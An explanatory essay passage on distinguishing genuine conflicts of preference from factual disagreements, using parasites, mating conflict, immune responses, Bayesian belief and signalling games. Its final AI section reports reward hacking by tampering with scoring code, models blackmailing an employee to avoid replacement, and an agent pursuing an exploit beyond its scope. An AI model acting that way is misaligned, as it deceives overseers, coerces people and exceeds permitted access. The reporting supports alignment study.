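Comparing hosts with one another wouldn't help much either. A host with a clearance rate of 0.9 instead of 1 would have a fitness of 2.82 instead of 2.83. The difference is tiny because the host's clearance rate is already at its best value. But if the parasite's virulence fell by the same amount, from 2 to 1.9, host fitness would rise to 3.14. To find the conflict, an experimenter therefore has to change one party's trait and measure the effect on the other.

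A conflict can also be hidden when both sides get better at opposing each other. Male water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds, have evolved traits for grasping females, and females have evolved traits for resisting them. If these traits evolved in step, the mating rate could stay the same for thousands of generations, and a biologist who measured only that rate would miss the conflict.

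Day and McLeod describe how an experiment could reveal a conflict between mates in species whose males transfer proteins to females during mating. The proteins can make a female invest more in her current offspring, and she may produce enzymes that break them down. If the two effects cancel out, the pair will seem to have no conflict. An experiment that increased the male's proteins might then help him and harm her, and one that increased her enzymes might do the opposite.

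Rowe and Day describe another approach, used in several long experiments. Biologists divide one population into two sets and let both evolve for many generations. In one set, females mate with several males, so selection can favour males that gain at a female's expense. In the other, the biologists give each female a single mate at random, so a male can do well only if his partner does. Afterwards, they compare how well females from the two sets reproduce, and they pair males from one set with females from the other.

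Rowe and Day warn that different evolutionary processes can produce similar patterns, so a difference between populations may not show that conflict caused the difference. They recommend combining measurements of selection with experiments that change the traits directly. For example, to show that a male's trait is part of a conflict over mating, a biologist needs evidence that the trait changes the mating rate and that this change helps the male and harms the female.

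### Two tapeworms in one host

Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *When parasites disagree*, revealed a conflict between parasites by changing which ones shared a host. The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* lives first in a copepod, a tiny crustacean, then in a stickleback fish, and finally in a bird. It reaches the fish when the fish eats the copepod, but a tapeworm younger than about ten days can't yet infect a fish and dies if its copepod is eaten.

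Young tapeworms make a copepod less active, which makes a fish less likely to eat it. Once the tapeworm can infect a fish, the copepod becomes more active again. Two tapeworms of different ages in one copepod should therefore be in conflict, even though they belong to the same species, because being eaten by a fish today would benefit the older one but kill the younger one. The younger tapeworm and the copepod both benefit if no fish eats the copepod today.

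Hafer and Milinski bred copepods in the laboratory so that no other parasites could affect the results. They exposed the copepods to tapeworms on day 0, day 7, both days or neither. When a copepod received more than one tapeworm, the tapeworms came from different families, so they had no close relatives to help. Every second day from day 9, the researchers dropped the copepods' plate by 3 millimetres to imitate a failed attack by a predator. They then filmed the copepods and recorded how often each one moved.

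They used 1,992 copepods in two experiments but analysed only those in which every tapeworm had established itself. This left 147 in the first experiment and 111 in the second, although the group sizes listed for the second add up to 121. The expected period of conflict was days 13 to 17, when the tapeworms from day 0 could infect fish and those from day 7 could not. The table shows the results for this period.

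| Tapeworms in the copepod | Activity of the copepod |
|---|---|
| One older | Higher |
| One younger | Lower |
| One older and one younger | No detectable difference from one older |
| One older and two younger | No detectable difference from one older |

If both tapeworms had influenced the copepod as they did when alone, its activity should have been in between. Instead, the older tapeworm prevailed. The second experiment tested whether it did so only because it was bigger. Two younger tapeworms have about the same combined volume as one older one, but adding a second younger one made no detectable difference.

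Tapeworms of the same age appeared to reinforce each other. Copepods with two tapeworms old enough to infect fish were more active than copepods with one, although the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.049 on one day and 0.026 on another). But two younger tapeworms did not reduce activity more than one did.

Hafer and Milinski conclude that the older tapeworm sabotages the younger one's manipulation. The experiment is good evidence that the older one's presence removes the younger one's effect, because the researchers decided which copepods received which tapeworms. It is weaker evidence of how this happens, since the younger tapeworm might simply stop manipulating a copepod that a fish will probably eat soon anyway, when fighting back would gain it little. In that case, the conflict between the tapeworms would be only potential.

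There are other limits too:

- Copepods with one older tapeworm were no more active than uninfected copepods, so the experiment did not show that older tapeworms push activity above its normal level.
- The researchers measured movement, not how many copepods fish ate. An earlier study had found that more active copepods were easier prey.
- Only 18 copepods in the first experiment had one tapeworm of each age, so the younger one may have had a small effect that the researchers couldn't detect.
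- Copepods in the wild rarely have two of these tapeworms, so it is unclear how strongly selection could have favoured sabotage.

The result also shows that the party with more to lose doesn't necessarily win. The younger tapeworm has more to lose because it always dies if it leaves the copepod too early, whereas an older one that stays longer may still reach a fish later.

In a follow-up experiment, *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation* (Hafer and Milinski, 2016), copepods were infected with the same tapeworm and with a roundworm that also needs to reach a fish. A roundworm that was ready to infect a fish completely cancelled the effect on the copepod of any parasite that wasn't ready. A tapeworm that was ready only partly cancelled the effect of a younger roundworm.

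In *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism*, Hafer and Milinski (2015) used a conflict between parasites in sticklebacks to study how host behaviour changes. They found that the parasites could make a fish take more risks simply by draining its energy, which leaves it hungry. A parasite can therefore shift an outcome in its favour without a special mechanism for controlling its host.

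The copepod also has an interest in the outcome. In *Behavior out of control*, Hafer‐Hahmann (2019) bred some copepods to resist the tapeworm's manipulation and others to be susceptible to it, to investigate whether these traits could evolve. A judge looking at a copepod infected with two tapeworms may therefore have to assess three pairs: the two tapeworms, and the copepod with each of them.

### Outcomes that are bad for both parties

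*The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (Rautiala and Gardner, 2023) shows that a conflict can push a trait to a value that is worse for both parties than either one's ideal, even though we might expect the outcome to fall somewhere between the two ideals.

The model represents a trait as a point on a line, with a different best value for each party. Each new mutation is controlled by one party and spreads if it brings the trait closer to that party's best value, even if it overshoots that value. Its effect on the other party doesn't influence whether it spreads.

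In the example of the bee and the flower, the best visit lasts 6 seconds for the plant and 10 for the bee. The table starts with visits of 8 seconds.

| Whose mutation spreads | New length of visit (seconds) | Distance from that party's best value |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | 4.5 | Falls from 2 to 1.5 |
| Bee | 15 | Falls from 5.5 to 5 |
| Plant | 1 | Falls from 9 to 5 |
| Bee | 18 | Falls from 9 to 8 |

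Every mutation helps the party that controls it at the time, but the visits end up much too long for both. Each party would have been better off if the visits had stayed at 8 seconds.

Rautiala and Gardner find that, in their model, if all mutations are equally likely, the next one to spread is at least as likely to put the trait outside the range between the two parties' best values as inside it. On average, both parties would do better by agreeing on the midpoint. But selection doesn't favour giving up the struggle, because a party that did so would tend to be worse off after the next change.

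Conflict over one trait can also harm traits that aren't in dispute. Suppose the plant and the bee would both do best with the same flower colour, but mutations that affect visit length also change the colour. A mutation can then spread because it improves visit length for one party, even though it makes the colour worse for both. When the model includes two or more traits linked in this way, each party would do better on average by letting the other have its ideal outcome than by continuing the conflict. If each mutation affects only one trait, the traits that aren't in dispute gradually reach their best values.

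These results assume that large mutations are as likely as small ones and that every beneficial mutation spreads. If most mutations were small, fewer would land far past a party's best value. The model also includes only two parties, so it doesn't cover cases where several parties can form alliances.

If a biologist studied the bees and flowers when visits lasted about 18 seconds, shorter visits would help both parties, and the two covariances would have the same sign. The biologist might conclude that there was no conflict, even though a conflict had produced the long visits. To find it, they would also have to test visits lasting between 6 and 10 seconds.

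### Testing parties that did not evolve

The same test works for people, companies and machines if we replace fitness with each party's ranking of outcomes. Day and McLeod's mathematics already applies to any two parties, with one controlling *x*, the other controlling *y*, and the success of each depending on both. For parties that did not evolve, the test has four steps:

1. Write down how each party ranks the outcomes, using evidence from outside the dispute.
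2. Change what one party does, within the range of things it could do, and keep the other party's behaviour fixed.
3. Compare the new outcome with the old one. If one party ranks the new outcome higher and the other ranks it lower, their preferences conflict.
4. Repeat this with the other party's behaviour and from several starting points, because the parties may agree about some changes and not others.

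Suppose two thermostats control the same room. One turns on a heater whenever the room is below 22°C, and the other turns on a cooler whenever it is above 18°C. If the heater and cooler are equally powerful, both may run all day while the room stays at 20°C, and a visitor would notice only a steady, comfortable temperature.

If someone unplugs the cooler, the room warms to 22°C. This is better by the ranking "nearer 22" and worse by the ranking "nearer 18", so the two thermostats' rankings conflict. The electricity bill would also have been a clue, since the heater and the cooler were using power to cancel each other out. The rankings still conflict while the cooler is unplugged, even though the two machines no longer counteract each other.

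If a party can react, the judge also has to decide whether to include its reaction in the comparison. For example, if a shop cuts its prices and a rival responds by cutting its own, comparing profits before and after both cuts would combine the effects of two decisions. To learn how the first shop's decision affects the rival, the judge needs to estimate what the rival's profits would have been if it had kept its prices the same.

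Day and McLeod point out that the test is also harder when the best outcome for a party depends on what everyone else is doing. For example, a male may benefit from transferring proteins that influence his mate only if he has many rivals. A tool for controlling her might also stop helping him once every male had one. In the same way, a driver would gain from a device that turned every traffic light green, but not if all the other drivers had one too. Anyone judging whether two parties conflict should therefore test them in the conditions they face, and again if those conditions change.

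## Ruling out a disagreement about facts

Two parties may push an outcome in opposite directions only because one of them is wrong about what will happen. The road-keeper who shut the half-open gate wanted the same result as the farmer but expected a flood. Before calling two such parties misaligned, we have to check whether they would still conflict if both knew the facts.

### Belief and attitude

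The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) built a theory of ethics around this distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains, two people *disagree in belief* when their beliefs can't all be true, and *disagree in attitude* when their desires can't all be satisfied. Smith and Jones, a couple, disagree in belief if Smith thinks their anniversary is in June and Jones thinks it is in July. They disagree in attitude if they want to dine together, but Smith wants a restaurant with music and Jones wants a quiet one.

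Stevenson also required that someone wants, needs or tries to make the beliefs or desires agree. The conflict definition omits this requirement because a tapeworm doesn't try to reach agreement with anyone.

People can agree or disagree in either respect, which gives four combinations. The table shows them for two medical researchers.

| | Same attitudes | Opposed attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| **Same beliefs** | They have nothing to dispute | They agree on which treatments may work but want to spend the money on different diseases |
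| **Different beliefs** | They want to cure the same disease but disagree about whether a treatment works | They disagree about the treatments and about which disease to cure |

A trial of the treatment could settle the dispute in the bottom left cell, but not the one in the top right. Stevenson gives a similar example, in which a mother doesn't want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway, so more facts about injuries may not settle their disagreement.

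Most real disputes involve both disagreement about facts and conflict over outcomes. When a union and a company argue over wages, they may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. But even if they agreed on every figure, the union would still want higher wages than the company would.

Stevenson's distinction suggests a test with three steps:

1. Find out what each party expects to happen under each option.
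2. Give both parties the same true information until their expectations match.
3. See whether they still favour opposite options.

If they don't, they disagreed only about facts. If they do, something other than the facts divides them.

Beliefs and attitudes also affect each other. Employees may turn against their chief executive when they learn how much she earns. They may always have ranked "a chief executive on that salary" low and only now learned that they have one. Describing the outcomes fully, including the salary, avoids mistaking this new knowledge for a change of preference. Desires can also distort beliefs, as when someone who wants one more drink decides that the pub must still be open. A false belief of this kind may return soon after someone corrects it.

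### Two sisters and an orchard

Ruth and Clare own an orchard together and have to decide whether to pick the apples tonight or wait a week. Apples picked tonight will be small. If the sisters wait, they will get a full crop unless there is a frost, which would destroy it. Both sisters value a full crop at 100, an early crop at 60 and a lost crop at 0.

Waiting is worth 100 × (1 − the probability of frost), so it beats picking tonight if the probability of frost is below 40%. Ruth thinks this probability is 20% and Clare thinks it is 70%.

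| Belief about frost | Value of waiting | Value of picking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 20% | 80 | 60 | Wait |
| Clare, 70% | 30 | 60 | Pick |
| Both, 30% | 70 | 60 | Wait |
| Both, 50% | 50 | 60 | Pick |

Once their probabilities match, the sisters make the same choice, whichever choice that is. They disagreed about a fact.

Giving both sisters the same forecast won't necessarily make their probabilities match, because they start from different ones. Suppose a forecast says there will be no frost, and such forecasts are four times as common before frost-free weeks as before frosty ones. By Bayes' rule, each sister should divide her odds of frost by four. Ruth's probability falls from 20% to 6%, and Clare's falls from 70% to 37%. Their probabilities still differ, but both are now below 40%, so both sisters choose to wait.

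If the forecast were less reliable, only twice as common before frost-free weeks as before frosty ones, Clare's probability would fall only to 54% and she would still want to pick. An observer might conclude that the sisters' preferences conflict, since they have read the same forecast and still disagree. A judge therefore has to check that the parties' expectations match, not only that they have seen the same evidence.

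Now suppose the sisters accept the same probability but value the crops differently. The table compares Ruth with two versions of Clare. *Cautious Clare* values a full crop at 100 and an early one at 80. *Cider-making Clare* prefers small, sharp apples, so she values an early crop at 90 and a full one at 80. A lost crop is worth 0 to everyone.

| Probability of frost | Ruth | Cautious Clare | Cider-making Clare |
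|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Wait | Wait | Pick |
| 30% | Wait | Pick | Pick |
| 100% | Pick | Pick | Pick |

Ruth and the Clare who makes cider have a conflict over outcomes, because they disagree even when they both know there will be no frost. If they both know there will be a frost, they agree and the conflict is hidden, so the judge should ask what each would choose with a frost and without one.

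Ruth and cautious Clare rank the three crops in the same order and disagree only when the weather is uncertain, because they differ over how much risk to take. Learning whether there will be frost could end their dispute, but it wouldn't show that either sister had been wrong. To count this as a conflict, a judge has to include risks such as "a 30% chance of losing the crop" among the things the sisters rank.

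### Inferring beliefs from choices

A judge who can't rely on what people say has to infer their beliefs from their choices. Stevenson described a chess expert who makes a weak opening move against a novice. An observer can't tell from the move alone whether the expert thinks it is strong or knows it is weak and wants to give the novice a chance.

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard method for separating belief from preference in 1954. In his theory, a person chooses between *acts*, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. The person prefers the act with the higher expected utility,

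Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(outcome of the act in state *s*),

where *P* is how probable they think each state is and *U* is how much they value each outcome. Savage proved that if someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, an observer can work out both *P* and *U* from them.

The observer infers what people believe by offering them bets. Suppose you can choose between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £10 if it stays dry. The prize is the same, so if you bet on rain, you presumably think rain is more likely. Savage also required you to bet the same way if the prize were £1,000, because the size of the prize shouldn't change how likely you think rain is.

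But this reasoning assumes that the money is worth as much to you when it rains as when it doesn't. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) examines what happens when a prize is worth different amounts in different states, which economists call *state-dependent utility*. Baccelli uses an example that the mathematician Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose that Smith is a surgeon, and we offer him bets to learn how likely he thinks she is to survive.

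Smith thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail. He would enjoy money only half as much if his wife died, so his stakes in success and failure are in the ratio 2 to 1. The table compares him with a colleague who thinks the operation has a 2/3 chance of success and would value money equally either way.

| Bet | Smith: probabilities (1/2, 1/2), stakes (2, 1) | Colleague: probabilities (2/3, 1/3), stakes (1, 1) |
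|---|---|---|
| £30 if it succeeds | 1/2 × 2 × 30 = 30 | 2/3 × 1 × 30 = 20 |
| £50 if it fails | 1/2 × 1 × 50 = 25 | 1/3 × 1 × 50 = 16.7 |
| £60 if it fails | 1/2 × 1 × 60 = 30 | 1/3 × 1 × 60 = 20 |

Smith's values are always 1.5 times his colleague's, so the two men rank every bet in the same order. Savage's method assumes equal stakes and therefore concludes that Smith also thinks the chance of success is 2/3.

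The same thing can happen with any probabilities. If we multiply each state's probability by some positive number, divide the stakes in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the choices stay the same. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls equal stakes a tacit convention that Savage's axioms do not imply.

Baccelli considers three other ways that Smith might react to his wife's death:

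- If nothing mattered to him any more, he would see no value in a bet on failure. Savage's method would conclude that he thought failure was impossible.
- If he became more cautious with money, his bets could imply different probabilities when the prizes changed.
- If he gave up worldly things and preferred to have less money, his bets would imply that an impossible event was more likely than failure.

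In the last two cases, Smith's choices break Savage's rules, so the observer can see that something is wrong. The observer gets no such sign if Smith stops caring about money or enjoys it half as much.

This limits what a judge can learn about a clash from choices alone. Two people may bet differently because their beliefs differ or because their stakes do, and they may bet alike even when both differ. Shared information doesn't solve the problem by itself, because if Smith and his colleague read the same test result, each should multiply his odds by the same factor, and they will go on ranking bets in the same order.

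Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs evidence beyond actual choices, such as what people would prefer in hypothetical situations. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) proposes adding a second uncertain event in which the person has no separate stake.

For example, suppose that Mrs Smith will have a scan before the operation. Once the outcome of the operation is fixed, Smith doesn't care what the scan showed. We can then offer him bets on the scan that pay only if the operation succeeds, and others that pay only if it fails. His stakes are the same on both sides of each bet, so they cancel out. Suppose his bets show that he thinks a clear scan has a probability of 0.8 if the operation is going to succeed and 0.2 if it is going to fail. If he also accepts that a clear scan has a probability of 0.5 overall, his probability of success *p* must satisfy

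0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

which gives *p* = 1/2, his true belief.

*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) instead uses how often people make each choice when they receive information. One application is detecting bias in loan approvals. A lender who turns down a group of applicants may believe that they are less likely to repay, or may dislike lending to them however likely they are to repay. Better data could correct a mistaken belief, but the dislike would remain.

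### Agreement that hides a conflict

Different beliefs can also make opponents agree. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. They rank the outcomes in opposite orders, but both want to fight because each is confident that he will win.

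They can agree to duel only because each is confident of winning. A duel is worth *p* − 5(1 − *p*) to a man who thinks he will win with probability *p*, which is positive only if *p* is more than 5/6, or about 83%.

| Beliefs about who will win | Value of the duel to the first man | Value of the duel to the second man |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives himself 85% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both give the first man 85% | 0.10 | −4.10 |
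| Both give each man 50% | −2 | −2 |

The two men can't both have more than a 5/6 chance of winning, so no shared belief would lead both of them to fight. If they learned that they were evenly matched, they would agree to go home. They would still be in conflict, though, because each would rather win than have no duel. Agreeing on what to do therefore doesn't show that they are aligned, so the judge has to compare how they rank the three outcomes.

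Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, meaning that people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants to build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to bring in foreign goods and end a way of life they consider backward. Others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience.

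This agreement is fragile. Suppose both groups value a little more convenience at 1 and having no bridge at 0. The modernisers value a complete transformation at +10 and think it has a 70% chance of happening. The traditionalists value it at −10 and think it has a 5% chance. The bridge is then worth 7.3 to the modernisers and 0.45 to the traditionalists. If a survey convinced everyone that the true chance was 50%, the bridge would be worth 5.5 to the modernisers and −4.5 to the traditionalists, and they would start to disagree about it.

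Mongin concludes that a government or charity shouldn't treat such agreement as a reason to build the bridge, though he doesn't think it is a reason against it either. Gilboa and colleagues similarly propose that society should have to respect unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a rule that a judge could use to detect spurious agreement. The judge would check that both parties want the deal, and also that there is a single set of beliefs under which both would still want it. Jack Sprat and his wife pass, because swapping fat for lean suits their tastes whatever they believe. The duellists fail, because no single set of beliefs would make both of them want to fight. The rule tests beliefs rather than tastes because tastes can't be wrong, but if two people hold incompatible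 beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken.

Even matching beliefs can mislead. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer then asks both whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (zero or two) or odd (one).

Suppose 10% of the balls are white. Someone who has drawn a black ball thinks there is a 90% chance that the other ball is also black, so they answer "even". Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks there is a 90% chance that theirs is the only white one, so they answer "odd". If both people answer "odd", both must have drawn a white ball, so the total is even and the answer they agree on is wrong.

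If they heard each other's answers, they would realise this and change their minds. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to Gilboa and colleagues' proposal. People may agree on the relevant probabilities and prefer the same option, but they would prefer a different one if they pooled their private information. So even when two parties hold the same beliefs, the judge should make sure they have shared their evidence.

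### Why opponents share less information

The test depends on the parties sharing what they know, but they have less reason to share it if their preferences conflict. Crawford and Sobel modelled this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

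Suppose a scout reports the size of a forest fire on a scale from 0 to 100, with every size equally likely. The fire chief wants to send a percentage of the crew equal to the size of the fire, and the scout wants the chief to send 10 percentage points more. Each person's loss grows as the square of the difference between the percentage the chief sends and the percentage that person wants.

If the chief believed exact reports, the scout would add 10 to each one. The chief would expect this and subtract 10, so the scout would add more. The chief therefore can't trust exact reports but can trust a vague one. Suppose the scout says only whether the fire is above or below 30. The chief sends 15% of the crew if it is below and 65% if it is above, the midpoints of the two ranges.

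| Size of fire | What the scout wants | Distance from 15% | Distance from 65% | Scout's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 15 | 35 | Below 30 |
| 29 | 39% | 24 | 26 | Below 30 |
| 31 | 41% | 26 | 24 | Above 30 |
| 80 | 90% | 75 | 25 | Above 30 |

The scout does best by telling the truth in every row, even though the two still disagree about how many people to send.

Sobel and Crawford prove that, under standard assumptions, the sender always divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth. With further assumptions, they show that messages can carry more information when the two parties' preferences are closer. In the fire example, the sender can use at most *N* ranges, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, and *b* is the gap between what the two parties want, as a fraction of the scale.

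| Gap between scout and chief | Largest number of ranges |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1 (the report says nothing) |

So a clash may continue after the parties have talked because the one who knew more had a reason to be vague. The chief may keep sending too few people to a large fire because the scout's report is too vague to show how large it is. An outsider might mistake this for a lack of information, though a conflict keeps the information from getting through.

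A judge can avoid this problem by using evidence that doesn't depend on trust. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. If the scout could send only genuine photographs, a scout who saw a very large fire would send one. The chief would take a missing photograph to mean a smaller fire, which would give scouts who saw the next largest fires a reason to send one too. Inspecting the fire directly would be simpler, as it was with the farmer's drainage ditch.

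### Systems without beliefs

An experimenter can test a tapeworm, which can't read a report, by changing only the signal it responds to and seeing whether its response changes.

Suppose a conservationist wants the turtle hatchlings to reach the sea. If the hotel switches off its lamps, the hatchlings get there, and the clash with the conservationist disappears.

A mindless system can make a mistake only relative to some ranking, so whether the hatchlings made an error depends on which ranking we use. The lamps gave them a false signal if we rank outcomes by the hatchlings' evolved function. But if we use their immediate target, they got what they ranked highest, and their preference conflicted with the conservationist's while the lamps were on.

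### Allergy, autoimmunity and graft rejection

The immune system usually protects the body against parasites and germs, but sometimes it harms the body instead. Three kinds of harm show how to tell an error from a conflict.

In an allergy, the immune system treats a harmless substance as a threat. Many people allergic to birch pollen also get an itchy mouth from raw apples, because an apple protein resembles one in the pollen. Most of them can eat cooked apple, because heat changes the protein's shape. Raw apple is no more dangerous than cooked apple, so the response depends on the protein's shape rather than on any harm the apple does. Doctors can treat some allergies by giving gradually increasing doses of the substance until the immune system tolerates it better.

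In *autoimmunity*, the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. In type 1 diabetes, it destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. In rheumatic fever, antibodies against a throat bacterium can also damage the heart, because parts of the bacterium resemble heart tissue. The person and the bacterium are in conflict, but the attack on the heart is an error.

In *graft rejection*, the immune system attacks a transplanted organ. It correctly detects that the organ came from someone else, but the patient wants to keep the organ. In 1954, surgeons in Boston changed what the immune system detected by transplanting a kidney between identical twins. The new kidney carried the same markers as the patient's own tissue, and his immune system did not reject it.

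A later series of operations showed the difference between rejection and autoimmunity. Surgeons gave people with type 1 diabetes part of a pancreas from a healthy identical twin. Because the twins' markers matched, the patients' immune systems didn't reject the tissue as foreign. But the autoimmune error remained, and in several patients the immune system destroyed the insulin-making cells again.

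Each case is either an error or a conflict between the patient and the immune system, depending on how we describe what the immune system steers towards.

| What the immune system steers towards | Allergy | Autoimmunity | Graft rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing whatever its receptors bind to | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| Removing germs, parasites and other people's tissue | Error | Error | Conflict |
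| Keeping the body alive and able to reproduce | Error | Error | Error |

Under the description in the top row, the immune system cannot make a mistake, because anything that triggers its response counts as a proper target. That is as unhelpful as saying that a thermostat prefers to do whatever its wiring makes it do. The bottom row gives the immune system's evolved function. For most of our history, tissue from another person's body was probably dangerous inside our own, and no one's survival depended on a donated kidney.

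The middle row best predicts what will happen to a patient this week. An immune system that steered towards keeping the patient alive would spare the new kidney, but a real one attacks the kidney unless it matches the patient's tissue or drugs suppress the attack. Graft rejection is therefore a conflict between the patient and their immune system. The patient has no such conflict with the lineage that shaped the immune system, since both do better if the patient lives.

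The treatments differ in the same way. Treating an allergy can make the immune system stop mistaking a food for a threat. Most transplant patients take drugs that weaken the immune system without correcting any mistake, which makes it less able to reject the organ but also less able to fight infection.

### When false alarms are worth having

A response to a harmless substance is an error, but the mechanism that produced it may still be working well. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the *smoke detector principle*. We accept a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast because one that never did might also miss a real fire. Nesse argues that natural selection has set defences such as vomiting, fever and fear in the same way.

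If a response costs *C*, a missed threat costs *L* and the probability of a threat is *p*, responding is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a response does 1 unit of harm, a missed parasite does 100, and 5 out of every 100 suspicious signals come from a parasite. Over 100 signals, responding every time does 100 units of harm and never responding does 500. Responding every time is therefore the better policy, even though it produces 95 false alarms for every 5 real ones. Someone who saw only a few of the false alarms might wrongly conclude that the system was broken.

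The person having the false alarms may want a different policy. Suppose a modern patient has access to a hospital, so a missed parasite would do them only 10 units of harm. Responding to a signal with a 5% chance of being a parasite prevents 0.5 units of harm on average but causes 1, so they would rather not respond. The patient's preferred policy now conflicts with the immune system's, even though both are based on the same 5% chance. More information about parasites wouldn't end this conflict, which comes from different stakes.

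These explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside, as in Mr Smith's case. A defence that fires too readily may be set for threats that are common, harmful, or both. For example, a 5% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 10 justify the same response. An experimenter would have to make the threat rarer but no less harmful, and see whether the defence changed over many generations.

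The principle also doesn't account for every overreaction. It explains why we should expect many false alarms that do little harm, but a severe allergic reaction to a peanut can kill, which makes that false alarm as harmful as the threats the response evolved to prevent.

### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

Some people expect AI systems to become better aligned as they learn more about what humans mean. On this view, a badly behaved AI is like Clare before the forecast, and better information would correct its behavior.

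Nate Soares argues that this confuses understanding a goal with pursuing it. He imagines developers who reward an AI for making people happy. During training, it tells jokes and buys flowers. Once it is more capable, it might lock everyone in separate cells and drug them, because its concept of happiness matched ours only in ordinary situations. Or it might never have been pursuing happiness, but a mixture of other goals that happened to balance each other in a way that produced helpful behaviour during training.

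In both cases, the AI might know that people don't want this. Soares points out that even GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could explain why drugging isolated people shouldn't count as making them happy. Developers could train an AI to predict what people mean by "happy" and separately reward it for something that only resembles happiness. Its goal would then differ from its prediction, even though the developers used the same word for both.

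If an AI correctly predicts what its users want and still does something else, telling it what they want won't resolve the clash. This can happen. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such solution was what the user had intended, it answered no every time.

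An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the model was using this knowledge while it worked. A person can know that the oven is on and still forget about it. A better test is to remind the model beforehand. Anthropic did this in a 2025 study in which models acted as email agents at fictional companies, and some blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. Explicit instructions not to do such things made the blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

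The reduction suggests that some of the behaviour came from not knowing, or not taking into account, what the company wanted. The remaining behaviour is harder to explain that way. But the companies were invented, and a model that treated the scenario as fiction may behave differently when it believes real people are involved.

The agent in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face was dealing with a real company, and it carried on after noting that an exploit was outside its intended scope. This supports Soares more strongly, though the agent also mentioned in its reasoning that its peers were doing the same. It may have concluded that the limit no longer applied, which would be a mistaken belief about what its operators would accept. Researchers could test this by telling such agents in advance that a limit holds whatever other agents do, checking that they can repeat this correctly, and seeing whether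 they still cross the limit when their peers do.

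## Ruling out a disagreement about means or a lack of ability

Two parties who agree on the facts can still get in each other's way because they have chosen different means to the same result. One party may also disappoint the other because it lacks the ability to do better. Both situations can look like a conflict over outcomes, so a judge has to rule them out separately.

### Another route to the same outcome

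Ana and Ben want to get a piano into a third-floor flat. Ana wants to take it up the stairs, and Ben wants to hoist it through the window. Both methods would work, and both people know it. A judge can test whether they disagree only about means:

1. Write down the final outcome that each party wants, using evidence from outside the dispute.
2. Find another route to that outcome, and make sure that both parties know where it leads.
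3. See whether they still oppose each other.

Suppose the caretaker unlocks a goods lift. If Ana and Ben agree to use it, their disagreement was about means. If Ben still insists on the window, he wants something the lift doesn't provide. Perhaps he has invited friends to watch the hoisting, in which case "the piano is upstairs" didn't fully describe the outcome he wanted.

The new route shouldn't be one that either party already favours, because people stop objecting when they get their own way. It also shouldn't add a cost. If Ana has to pay £200 for the lift, she may refuse it because of the price.

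A coin toss is an easier check. If Ana and Ben care only about where the piano ends up, either method is better than not moving it, so both should be willing to let a coin decide. Someone who refuses may expect one method to work better, which is a disagreement about facts, or may care about something besides the piano. A dispute purely about means should therefore end once the parties find a way to coordinate.

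The test also works on animals. Suppose two ants are dragging a crumb and a twig blocks their way. One pulls left, the other pulls right, and the crumb doesn't move. If an experimenter removes the twig and both ants then head for the same nest, they were opposed only over the route. Ants from different nests would keep pulling in different directions after the twig was gone.

### Genes that correct each other

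Queller and Strassmann describe cases where genes push a trait in opposite directions without being in conflict. For example, one gene overshoots the trait's best value and another corrects it.

Suppose a snail does best with a shell 5 mm thick, but its shell is only 3 mm thick. A mutation in gene A adds 3 mm, and it spreads because 6 mm is closer to the best thickness than 3 mm. A mutation in gene B then removes 1 mm, and it spreads too. The two mutations have opposite effects, but both genes do best when the shell is 5 mm thick. If the first mutation had added exactly 2 mm, selection wouldn't have favoured the second.

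The growth of a mouse embryo involves a real conflict, though it looks similar. The father's copy of the gene *IGF2* speeds up growth, while the mother's copy of another gene makes a receptor that breaks down the *IGF2* protein. The father's genes do best with a larger embryo than the mother's genes do, partly because her later offspring may have other fathers. If an experimenter set the embryo's growth at the level best for the father's genes, selection on the mother's genes would still favour slower growth.

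A gene can also have both a useful effect and a harmful one. Suppose a gene protects mosquitoes from an insecticide but slows their flight, and a second gene makes them fast again. The second gene reverses one effect of the first, but both do best in a mosquito that is protected and fast.

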